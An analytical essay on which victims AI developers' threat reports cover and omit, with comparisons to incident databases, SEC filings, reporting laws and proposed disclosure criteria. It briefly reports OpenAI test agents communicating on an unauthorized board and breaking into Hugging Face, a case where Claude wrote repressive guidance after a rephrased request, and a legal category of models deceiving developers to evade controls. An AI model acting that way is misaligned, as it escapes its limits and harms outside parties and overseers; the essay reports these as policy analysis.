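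The rarity of attackers makes this worse. Suppose 100 of 800 million users are planning an attack, and a system detects 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in every 100,000 other users. It would flag about 8,000 harmless people, and only about 1% of everyone flagged would be planning an attack. Unlike false alarms in OpenAI's crisis estimates, which only distort a percentage, these could put innocent people in custody.

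Human reviewers are supposed to remove most of these errors, but there have to be enough reviewers to do it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

OpenAI's decision not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account looks like an obvious mistake partly because everyone now knows what happened next. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many other accounts OpenAI banned for similar conversations in 2025 without telling the police, and how many of those users went on to hurt somebody. Referring ten such accounts would have been easy to justify, but referring 50,000 would have meant thousands of police visits to people who were writing fiction or venting anger. OpenAI has not published the number of such accounts, and nobody can know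 whether a referral would have stopped this attack.

Privacy is a good reason to set a careful threshold and keep individual conversations out of public reports, but a weak reason to withhold totals. A count of referrals doesn't identify anyone, and OpenAI could group small countries together if a national figure might expose someone.

OpenAI already publishes this kind of table for government requests, so readers can see how often it turns them down. Its policy allows it to answer these requests only when there is valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. For July to December 2025, it listed 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one, affecting one account. The figures don't include cases in which OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative, where the user may have even less chance to object.

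If OpenAI published only its total number of referrals to the police, politicians might treat a low number as negligence, as Senator Blackburn did when some companies' child-abuse reports fell. OpenAI would then have a reason to refer more people on weaker evidence. Also publishing how many referrals the police judged unfounded would reduce that pressure, although OpenAI would depend on the police for that figure.

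## Which victims appear across the reports, and how that shapes views of risk

OpenAI's case studies leave out the people its users threaten and the users who fall into crisis, and the other developers' reports have much the same gaps. The table below combines OpenAI's 31 cases, Anthropic's 42 from September 2026, Google's 36, and two Microsoft disclosures (the February 2024 account of five hacking groups and the Storm-2139 lawsuit), along with routine counts. "Case" means the developer described at least one incident aimed at the group, "count" means it gave only a number, and "absent" means it did neither.

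| Victim group | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State bodies | Case | Case | Case | Case |
| Companies | Case | Case | Case | Case |
| Defrauded consumers | Case | Case | Phone malware only | Absent |
| Civil society | Case | Case | Case | Case |
| Children | Count | Count | Count | Count |
| People in sexualised images | Absent | Absent | Absent | Case, through a lawsuit |
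| The user | Count, published once | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The developer itself | Case | Case | Case | Case |

Microsoft's column is based on much less material than the others, so "absent" is weaker evidence there. "Case" also implies more detail than Google often gives, since it often reports little more than that a group was among a hacker's targets.

All four developers describe attacks by hostile strangers on governments, companies, activists and the developers themselves. When the victims are children, people in sexualised images or users in crisis, the harm often comes from someone the victim knows or from the product itself.

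OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in how much they write about scams and surveillance. Someone who read only OpenAI's reports would think of scams as a leading misuse of chatbots, while a reader of Anthropic's alone might barely think of them. Part of the difference may reflect how people use the products, since several of Anthropic's surveillance cases involved building software, which many people use Claude for. But neither company breaks down its published bans by type of misuse, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is due to which cases each company chooses to report.

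### How far the predictions held

As predicted, OpenAI and Anthropic mention civil society more often than cybersecurity firms did, though Google does not. But dissidents and minorities mostly appear when the accused is a rival of the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic published seven cases in which civil society was the main victim. They traced six to China and the seventh to the French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties and think tanks.

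None of the 109 cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accuses a US government body. Six involve someone in a country that is an ally or close partner of the United States:

- a marketing company in the Philippines, whose client OpenAI did not name
- a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites
- an Istanbul technology company that sold a system for manipulating Malaysian elections
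- a lone operator in Kenya who wrote fake grassroots posts
- a surveillance vendor, apparently Israeli-Singaporean, that sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by political leaning
- officials of the United Arab Emirates

Only the last of these cases involves an accusation against a friendly government. The accusation is serious because Anthropic wrote that the operator had also compiled files on UN investigators who criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan, and on 18 members of the European Parliament. Five of the six cases come from Anthropic's September report, so the theory fits OpenAI and Google better than it fits Anthropic.

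Some of the accused were paying customers. The consultant who built Mali's surveillance system, for example, subscribed to Claude. But he was one person, and losing his subscription cost Anthropic very little. None of the accused was a large company or government agency that had a contract with the developer.

Some of this skew may have innocent causes. China, Russia and Iran may run more of these operations. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in those countries, so a police officer there breaks its rules just by logging in, and the company checks for such logins. A police officer in an allied country would have to break some other rule to draw Anthropic's attention.

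Misuse by large customers can also be harder to detect. Some businesses use AI models under "zero data retention", which means the developer keeps no copy of what they type. One of Anthropic's biological cases involved a platform that reached Claude partly through partners with this arrangement, and Anthropic concluded that it needs at least some retained data to identify misuse. If the biggest customers are the most likely to have this arrangement, they would be missing from threat reports even if investigators treated all customers alike.

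The evidence is mixed on whether developers publish mainly what flatters them. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, from the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, calls the disclosures marketing, designed to show that a developer detected an attack, stopped it and added new protections. Forrester still considers them valuable because only the developers can see this activity. Most cases fit Forrester's description, but Anthropic also published some of Claude's failures. In one, Claude refused to write a Chinese police report on suppressing dissent, then complied when the user rephrased the request, producing guidance that named ten private citizens to be put under "control".

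Without a breakdown of the bans, no one can test the prediction that routine fraud makes up a smaller share of published cases than of banned accounts.

### Permitted customers and the developer's own agents

The table leaves out harm caused by customers the developer has approved, such as any part Claude played in the US strike on Iran.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft had examined its own business records, not the customer's content.

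Here a large government customer from an allied country broke the rules, and the theory predicts that such cases will be missing from threat reports. Journalists found the breach, and Microsoft's president described the company's response in a message to employees, which Microsoft also published. He did not estimate how many people the unit had recorded. Anthropic, by contrast, published a full case study of Mali's system. The two companies were in different positions, since Microsoft had promised its customer not to read the stored data and Anthropic could see the consultant's requests. But people in both countries have the same interest in knowing that their calls were recorded.

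The reports also leave out harm done by a developer's own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California sued the company over it in November.

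The incident isn't among the 31 cases, although OpenAI did not hide it. The series covers people who misuse OpenAI's models, and nobody outside OpenAI had misused anything here. Someone who relied on the series to learn about AI-enabled hacking would find five cases but not this one. Across the cases OpenAI and Anthropic published, the developer was the main victim in eight and the source of the attack in none.

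### What the incident database contains

Independent records can show which victims the developers overlook, though each has its own bias. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers edit. It held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Almost every entry names the parties harmed or nearly harmed. Details such as the type of harm and the sector affected are optional, and contributors fill them in unevenly.

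In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) took the 869 incidents in the database as of January 2025 and the risks that developers mention in Hugging Face model cards, and sorted both by type of harm. Misuse made up just over 22% of the recorded harms and 4% of the risks in the model cards.

This gap is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic than it may seem, because the "developers" in the comparison are all the people and companies that had put a model card on Hugging Face by July 2024, including hobbyists. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections were an unfilled template. Rao and colleagues also counted copied text each time it appeared, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, so the wording of a few popular cards largely determines the 4%. The 22% may also be slightly high. An OpenAI model sorted the risks, and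 when Rao and colleagues tested it on risks that people had already labelled, many of its disagreements with the human labels came from putting a risk under misuse.

Threat reports are about misuse, so it is more useful to compare kinds of misuse. Rao and colleagues put about twice as many incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (15% of all incidents) as under disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence (7%). In the classification they used, the fraud category also includes humiliating or sexual images of people.

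The developers' cases have the opposite balance. OpenAI published 17 cases of influence operations or surveillance and five of scams. Anthropic published 19 of the former and one of the latter. Neither published any cases about intimate-image abuse.

The database also has a large gap, because it contains almost no cyberattacks or weapons cases. Fraud, propaganda and spying account for nearly all the misuse in it. In Anthropic's report, hacking, conventional weapons and biological misuse make up 16 of the 42 cases. A reporter can interview someone who lost money to a fake video call, but will rarely find out that a hacker had help from Claude. So the database can't show that developers write too much about hacking, but it does suggest that they write too little about fraud and sexual images, since these are common even in a record that depends on what reporters find interesting.

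### Detectors for the wrong deepfakes

Researchers who build deepfake detectors seem to have focused on a similarly narrow set of victims. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 438 research papers from 2017 to 2025 by the kind of fake they were meant to catch. Of the 389 that addressed a particular threat, 276 (71%) dealt with face-swapped or talking-head video, which the field associates with public figures. Another 111 dealt with cloned voices, almost entirely in recordings rather than live phone calls. One dealt with sexual images made by the victim's peers. None of the 13 widely cited benchmarks that Raza examined covered such images.

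There is no documented case of a fake video deciding a major election in 2024. Other harms grew quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 13 AI-generated child-abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea, fake sexual images spread through more than 500 schools in 2024, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors.

Raza gives three reasons why the research didn't focus on where the harm was. Papers are easier to publish if they use an established benchmark, and the established ones contain public figures. Researchers can share footage of celebrities, but they can't share sexual images of victims, and the law forbids them to collect child-abuse material. A fake video of a president also gets far more attention than any one fake of a schoolgirl, so funding tends to go to research on fakes of public figures.

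The last two reasons plausibly apply to threat reports. OpenAI can illustrate an influence operation with screenshots of its posts, but it could not do the same for intimate-image abuse. A Chinese plot against a prime minister will also get more coverage than another case of a man using an app to make a fake nude image of a colleague.

Raza wrote the paper to argue for a change in research priorities, and it acknowledges most of the weaknesses in its evidence. Raza classified the sample using keyword rules, without a separate check by hand. The sample includes few papers from security and human-computer interaction conferences, where work on intimate images is more likely to appear, so the count of one paper is certainly too low. The harm figures count different things, such as videos, complaints and schools, so they can't be added up into shares to compare with the 71%. Even so, the ratio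 of 276 to one is large enough that a great many errors could be corrected without reversing the imbalance.

Raza takes most seriously the objection that a disastrous political deepfake may still come. That is possible, and someone should prepare for it. Someone should also prepare for the biological and military cases in Anthropic's report, most of which have no victims yet. A developer that waited for victims before publishing these cases would publish too late. This justifies including rare and catastrophic risks, but it doesn't justify leaving out common harms, which take little effort to count.

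### How the reports reach policymakers and the press

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a shared assessment of AI risks. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks among the year's main developments, citing "security analyses by AI companies". They wrote that harms from scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited".

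A minister who reads these summaries will learn that the evidence on hacking is growing and that nobody knows how large the fraud problem is. Both statements are accurate, but they partly reflect what developers have chosen to publish, because developers hold records of fraud too. Developers prefer new cases to common ones, and the report's scope reinforces the effect of that preference. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves several established ones, such as bias and privacy, to other bodies.

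Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied some of the evidence and were among the companies that reviewed a draft, so they also commented on how the writers used that evidence. This isn't evidence of undue influence, since about 30 civil society organisations also reviewed the draft and the writers had full discretion over the text.

Journalists narrowed the selection again when they covered Anthropic's September 2026 report. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) opened with Russian espionage and Chinese AI companies, and a later Reuters story opened with biological weapons. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO began with cyberattacks, surveillance and biological research, but also quoted Anthropic's warning that the cases weren't typical. CyberScoop led with the shrinking skill gap between state hackers and lone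 criminals, and Axios put government spying in its headline. The Next Web listed five kinds of operation in its first paragraph, none of them scams.

None of the six began with the fake dating apps, although the apps had deceived more people than any other case in which Anthropic could count people directly. An editor can defend each choice, but a reader who saw only the headlines and first lines would not have learned that ordinary consumers were among the victims.

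News coverage can also make several developers' reports look like independent confirmation of one another. When Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* noted that Anthropic was joining Microsoft and OpenAI in raising the alarm, and cited their earlier disclosures about China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. Separate evidence from three companies makes it more likely that state hackers use AI, but not that they are the main problem, because all three companies had reasons to choose that kind of case. The article also reported the response of China's foreign ministry, which said Anthropic had made accusations without evidence.

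That disclosure reached Congress within days. Senator Chris Murphy wrote on X that AI was "going to destroy us" unless regulating it became a national priority. Yann LeCun was replying to that post when he complained about "dubious studies." The House Homeland Security Committee then asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify about the campaign.

Legislators don't depend on threat reports, though. Senator Grassley took up child abuse because of a total that turned out to be mostly false alarms. Parents whose children had died after long conversations with chatbots testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, two months before the espionage report came out. Grieving families and their lawyers brought harm to users to Congress's attention, which can happen only when someone has died or been badly hurt and the family is willing to speak in public.

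The reports may also affect how businesses spend money. Forrester advises security chiefs to use them as "ammo" when they ask for bigger budgets. If the chiefs do so, any extra money will go towards protecting companies, which already have security staff.

### What is known about public belief

The evidence shows that experts cited the threat reports, that journalists led with certain cases and that politicians responded to them, but it doesn't show that the reports have made the public fear Chinese hackers more than scams or chatbots that encourage self-harm. For example, the headline of Qasim (2025), *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, attributes growing fear to a disclosure, but the line beneath it refers to researchers' warnings, not to a change in public opinion.

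The press also covered misuse before most of these reports existed. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 12,385 articles about harmful effects of AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The share of articles that covered misuse ranged from 31% in the United States to 39% in Australia. OpenAI's first threat report came out two years into that period and Anthropic's came out after it ended, so the reports can't explain much of that coverage.

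The category closest to harm to users includes over-reliance on AI, unsafe use and loss of human control over decisions. It got the least coverage overall, at no more than 11% of articles in any country. The developers were silent about harm to their own users, and the news at the time gave it little coverage too, though the lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 have probably increased that coverage since.

The figures for misuse also combine very different fears. Right-leaning American outlets covered misuse most often, in 43% of their articles, but some of those articles were about governments using AI to promote left-wing views. The sample contains only English-language articles, and Allaham and colleagues could retrieve fewer than a fifth of the articles they found, mostly from sites without a paywall.

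Allaham and colleagues cite earlier research in which news coverage influenced public opinion, so the choice of cases in the reports plausibly affects what people worry about. They measured coverage but did not ask readers what they believed. To establish that the reports affect beliefs, researchers would have to show one group a case about state hackers and another a case about a dating scam, then ask both which dangers of AI worried them most.

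## What the law makes developers disclose

Developers choose what goes into a threat report, but companies listed on US stock markets must file descriptions of the risks that matter most to their business with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The filings are public, and a company that misleads its investors can face fines or lawsuits. If compulsory disclosure covered the victims whom threat reports leave out, harms to them should appear in these filings.

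### Nine thousand incidents and the filings around them

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. The incidents come from three public databases and run from January 2016 to September 2026. Two Claude models sorted both the incidents and the filings' warnings about AI into the same 24 types of risk. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company that provided or used the AI system had already warned of that type of risk, and whether its next filing did so.

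They could do this for only 1,901 incidents, mainly because most of the others involved no company that files with the SEC.

| Before the incident | After the incident | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Warning | 845 (44.5%) |
| No warning | Warning, or a report of the incident | 99 (5.2%) |
| Warning | No warning | 7 (0.4%) |
| No warning | No warning | 950 (50.0%) |

For half of the incidents, the company never disclosed the type of risk. Filings covered 67% of system failures (an AI system making errors, behaving unreliably or coming under attack), but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and damage to the supply of reliable news. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

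Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the method. In the first, a student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for help with homework, and it told the student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors in January 2024 that its AI work might bring risks related to "harmful content", so the incident counts as covered. Alphabet's next annual filing repeated the warning and added a legal risk unrelated to the incident. In the second incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet did not warn of that type of harm before or after the incident.

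### Whose losses are material

The two incidents also show the difference between two tests of materiality, which determine what a company should disclose. Under financial materiality, which US securities law uses, a company must disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A chatbot that threatens people can lead to lawsuits and lost customers, so Alphabet's investors have much more reason to care about it than about a Turkish newspaper's lost readers. Under impact materiality, a company must also disclose serious risks to other people, even if those risks never cost it anything, so Alphabet would have to consider the newspaper as well.

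Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies tend to mention a harm in their filings once somebody can make them pay for it. A person who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but nobody in particular can sue because the news has become less trustworthy. This explanation fits the overall pattern, but it fits the Turkish case less well, because the outlets were identifiable businesses with measurable losses. The size of the company may matter more there. The researchers suggest that size may also explain Amazon's filings, which mentioned no harm from AI before or after a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, sending 24 workers to hospital. One accident is probably too small to interest investors in a company that large.

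Fraud is an important exception. In 42% of fraud incidents, companies never disclosed the type of risk involved, although investors might be expected to worry about fraud. In most of these incidents, a user or an outsider misused the system, for example to run fake celebrity adverts on Facebook, and the people deceived bore the losses. US law also largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

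The study has no separate figure for people in sexualised images, because its fraud category also includes intimate deepfakes. A company that warned investors only about scams would therefore count as having disclosed the risk of intimate deepfakes too.

### How much the figures can bear

The study is less informative about misuse than its size suggests. Misuse accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched incidents, largely because news reports often don't name the company whose AI a criminal used. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic, which also ranks high. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents.

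Language models did the sorting, and they can misread news stories and legal texts. The researchers compared the main model's sorting with a person's on 100 incidents and found an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is reassuring, but 100 incidents is a small test for 24 types of risk.

The matching is a bigger worry, but its errors mostly overstate disclosure, because a single general sentence about a company's AI counts as a warning. A model reread 94 covered incidents beside the matching passages and classified 46 passages as describing harm from the same kind of system, 43 as general and five as not matching. A stricter test would have put more than half of these incidents in the undisclosed group.

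The 2% figure for harms to society depends more on how risks are categorized. When the researchers used seven broad risk categories instead of 24 narrow ones, the undisclosed share of these harms fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about damage to the news. The undisclosed share of system failures stayed at 33%, so the gap between the two remained but was smaller.

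Disclosure has grown quickly, with the undisclosed share of incidents falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise across more than 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI among their risks grew from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, though many of the warnings were generic.

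The new warnings don't seem to be a response to people getting hurt. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases in which a company disclosed a type of AI risk for the first time, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the disclosures came after the release of ChatGPT, when many more people began writing about AI.

Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to fine companies for harms to others, so that those harms matter to investors and companies include them in their filings. Public disclosure can change behaviour. Injuries in US mines fell after operators had to put their safety records in financial filings, according to research they cite. But the operators had to publish records of actual injuries. Fines alone might lead companies only to add another general sentence about risk, since just 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company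 to revise its warning in a way that referred to what had happened.

### What triggers a report to the authorities

Newer laws require developers to report certain incidents whether or not they matter to investors. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date still listed in November (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026). The EU's reporting duty for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

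Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must report a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
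- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Misuse by an outsider will usually have to fit the second kind, which has two conditions. First, there must be a risk that a single incident will cause "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion in property damage. Second, the model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

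Only the fourth kind requires no injury or damage, and it protects the developer's control over its own model. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents might fall under it, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) are almost word for word the same as California's. Both states considered broader ones. In California, late amendments limited some types of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. An earlier New York text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, included "unauthorized use of a frontier model" if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That might have covered some of the misuse in threat reports, but the governor signed an amended version without it on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes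 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The EU's threshold is far lower. Its AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
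- serious harm to property or the environment

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the same for imminent danger | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
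| What the law provides for others to see | A yearly anonymised summary for lawmakers and the governor, from 2027 | The same, from 2028 | No publication of individual reports |
| Maximum fine for failing to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | |

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, must state the harm caused and the parties affected, and must look for incidents in news reports, research and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). California and New York require their reporting forms to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither state's law requires the form to cover who was hurt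 or how many people were affected.

### Three victims under three laws

Suppose a man loses $1,200 to a dating scammer who used a chatbot to write the messages. A woman's former colleague uses an image model to make a fake nude picture of her. Criminals use a coding model to break into a hospital, which has to turn patients away for a week. All three victims are in the EU. The models are powerful enough for all three laws to apply, and the developers know that the offenders used them.

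| Victim | California | New York, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defrauded man | No | No | Probably not |
| The woman in the image | No | No | Possibly |
| The hospital | No, while people direct the attack | No, while people direct the attack | Probably, if patients suffer serious harm |

A scam that takes $1,200 from each victim would need more than 830,000 victims to pass $1 billion in losses. Even then, it would count in California or New York only if the model had run it without meaningful human oversight. In the EU, the test is "serious harm to property", and it seems doubtful that one person's loss of $1,200 would meet it. It is less clear what a developer should do about a network that takes the same amount from thousands of people.

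The two state laws don't cover the fake picture because it causes no physical injury or property damage. In the EU, making it may breach rules that protect the woman's privacy and dignity. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, and fake nudes are now easy to foresee. But the guidance is for high-risk AI systems and, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out, does not address the separate duty on general-purpose models. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a private user's act. That argument would be harder to make if the image came from an app that breaks the EU's new ban on nudification.

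Most surprisingly, the attack on the hospital falls outside the definition in California and New York if a criminal directs the model, even if more than 50 patients die, because the criminal's direction counts as human oversight. If the model acted alone, the attack would still have to pass one of the two thresholds. Even if 17 victims of the extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report had each paid the top demand of $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold.

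According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the EU's code of practice requires a developer to report if it reasonably suspects that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The AI Act's own definition also requires the disruption to be irreversible, so a cyberattack that closes a hospital for a week may not qualify. If a patient died because an ambulance was diverted, the death alone would probably meet the definition. The hospital may have to report the attack under cybersecurity law anyway, but it may not know that AI was involved.

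The EU's wording also covers some harm to users. If a chatbot's answers contributed to a user's suicide, they "indirectly" led to a death, and the developer would have to report it. California and New York would require a report only if the death came from something like a loss of control over the model. The clear exception in the United States is the duty to report child sexual abuse material, which applies to even a single known image.

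Even the shooting in Tumbler Ridge would fall outside the state definitions, because it killed or injured fewer than 50 people and a person carried it out.

### Why the public would still see little

Because of these thresholds, the laws don't cover harms to most of the people in threat reports, or to most of the people missing from them. The thresholds make sense for laws about catastrophes, since a state emergency office doesn't need a report on every romance scam and developers would struggle to write them all.

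California and New York keep reports of qualifying incidents confidential by exempting them from their public-records laws. California's legislators reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good argument during an attack but a weaker one a year later. The yearly summaries must be anonymous, so readers may not learn which developer's model was involved, and because the reporting thresholds are so high, the first summaries could be nearly empty. In the EU, Allmendinger and colleagues note, serious incidents are reported to the authorities and not to the public, so a patient of the hacked hospital might never learn of a report made because of harm to them.

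New York's new office may add reporting or publication requirements by rule, including for information gathered after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). The office could probably use that power to make developers state how many people an incident harmed, without new legislation.

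## Criteria for disclosure in the public interest

Security teams have spent decades working out who should learn about an attack, how soon and in how much detail. AI developers could adopt several of their norms, but most of these depend on the victim having a security team.

### What cybersecurity norms solved and where they stop

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure settled an old dispute over when to publish software flaws. Publishing a flaw at once gave attackers a head start, but a researcher who told only the software's maker might wait years for a fix. Under the compromise, the researcher tells the maker privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days, after which the details can become public. Threat reports could use a similar deadline so that secrecy justified during an investigation doesn't become permanent. The norm doesn't help with harms that a software update can't fix, such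 as romance scams.

Even for flaws in their own products, AI companies have adopted this norm unevenly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Ninety-six of them (36%) had no channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks. Reports of model extraction (copying a model through its answers) were in scope 90% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output and 27% for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

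Unlike model extraction, which mainly hurts the developer, harmful output can hurt anybody. The difference has a reasonable explanation, since these programmes often pay for flaws an engineer can fix, and nearly anyone can get a model to produce something harmful. But a woman who discovers that an image model makes sexual pictures of her still needs somewhere to report it. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents and found that most involved harmful content, while the companies concentrated on technical flaws. The 36% doesn't describe the largest developers, because companies that build their own models were typically among the 17% that specified which AI reports they accept.

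Security companies used different names for the same flaw until the CVE list, begun in 1999, gave each flaw a number. MITRE ATT&CK did something similar for attackers' methods. Threat reports on AI still have this naming problem. Anthropic uses its own label, GTG-20006, for a Russian espionage group and considers its findings consistent with public reporting on a group known as Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had described the same way of attacking hotel guests under a third name, CaptiveCrunch. Someone adding up victims across reports could easily count the same guests twice.

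A CVE number identifies a flaw and an ATT&CK entry identifies a method, so neither helps track who was hurt. Their AI counterparts have the same limit. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, not attacks that people carry out with them, and the AI Vulnerability Database had only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports publicly available when Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed it. Krawczyk and colleagues also describe a harm taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which is closer to what threat reports need. An event counts as an AI harm under this taxonomy only if an identifiable entity experienced the harm.

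The Traffic Light Protocol lets security teams share findings without losing control of them. The sender attaches a colour that limits how far the information may travel:

- red, for the individual recipients only
- amber, for the recipient's organisation and those of its clients who need to know
- green, for the wider security community
- clear, for everyone

The labels have no legal force, but they make people more willing to share information. The labels do little for anyone outside the network, such as a small charity.

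Readers also can't tell a firm finding from a guess, a weakness that confidence levels address. US intelligence agencies separate the probability of a claim from the quality of the evidence. In their standards, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%, while analysts rate their confidence separately as high, moderate or low. OpenAI wrote that the "Date Bait" scam "very likely originated in Cambodia", but its February report has no key to such phrases. Developers also apply these words mostly to the offender's identity, so readers may not learn how sure the investigators are that anyone lost money.

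Incident-reporting laws added deadlines. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, important organisations must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The US law known as CIRCIA sets 72 hours for serious incidents at critical infrastructure companies and 24 hours for ransom payments, though these duties begin only when a final rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA takes effect. Reporting in stages is a good idea for AI developers too, since the first account of a case is usually incomplete. But these laws put the duty on the organisation under attack, so they don't require a developer to report that somebody used its model to attack a hospital. They also don't cover people who lose money to scammers.

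Notifying victims is the norm that would change threat reports most. Since 2021 Apple has warned users it believes were targeted by mercenary spyware. It refers them to Access Now's helpline but doesn't explain what prompted the warning, so attackers learn little. Apple can do this because the targets are its own customers. An AI developer usually has only the offender's account, which may contain nothing about the victim except a first name or a user name on another company's app. That makes notifying victims harder, but also more important, because the developer may hold the only record of the crime. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks* cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement.

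### Eight criteria

The criteria below are a proposal, not an existing standard. They apply to any threat report, and "unknown" is an acceptable answer to most of them.

1. State the period, the services and the kinds of harm that investigators searched for, and name the kinds they left out.
2. State the rule for choosing which cases to publish, and how many cases the developer chose from.
3. Give the number of accounts banned, cases investigated and cases published for each kind of harm, with the totals.
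4. Describe the victims by victim group and by country or region, and say how many people and organisations suffered harm.
5. Say whether anyone told the victims and what help they received.
6. Grade the evidence of harm separately from the evidence about the offender, and measure the harm by what victims lost.
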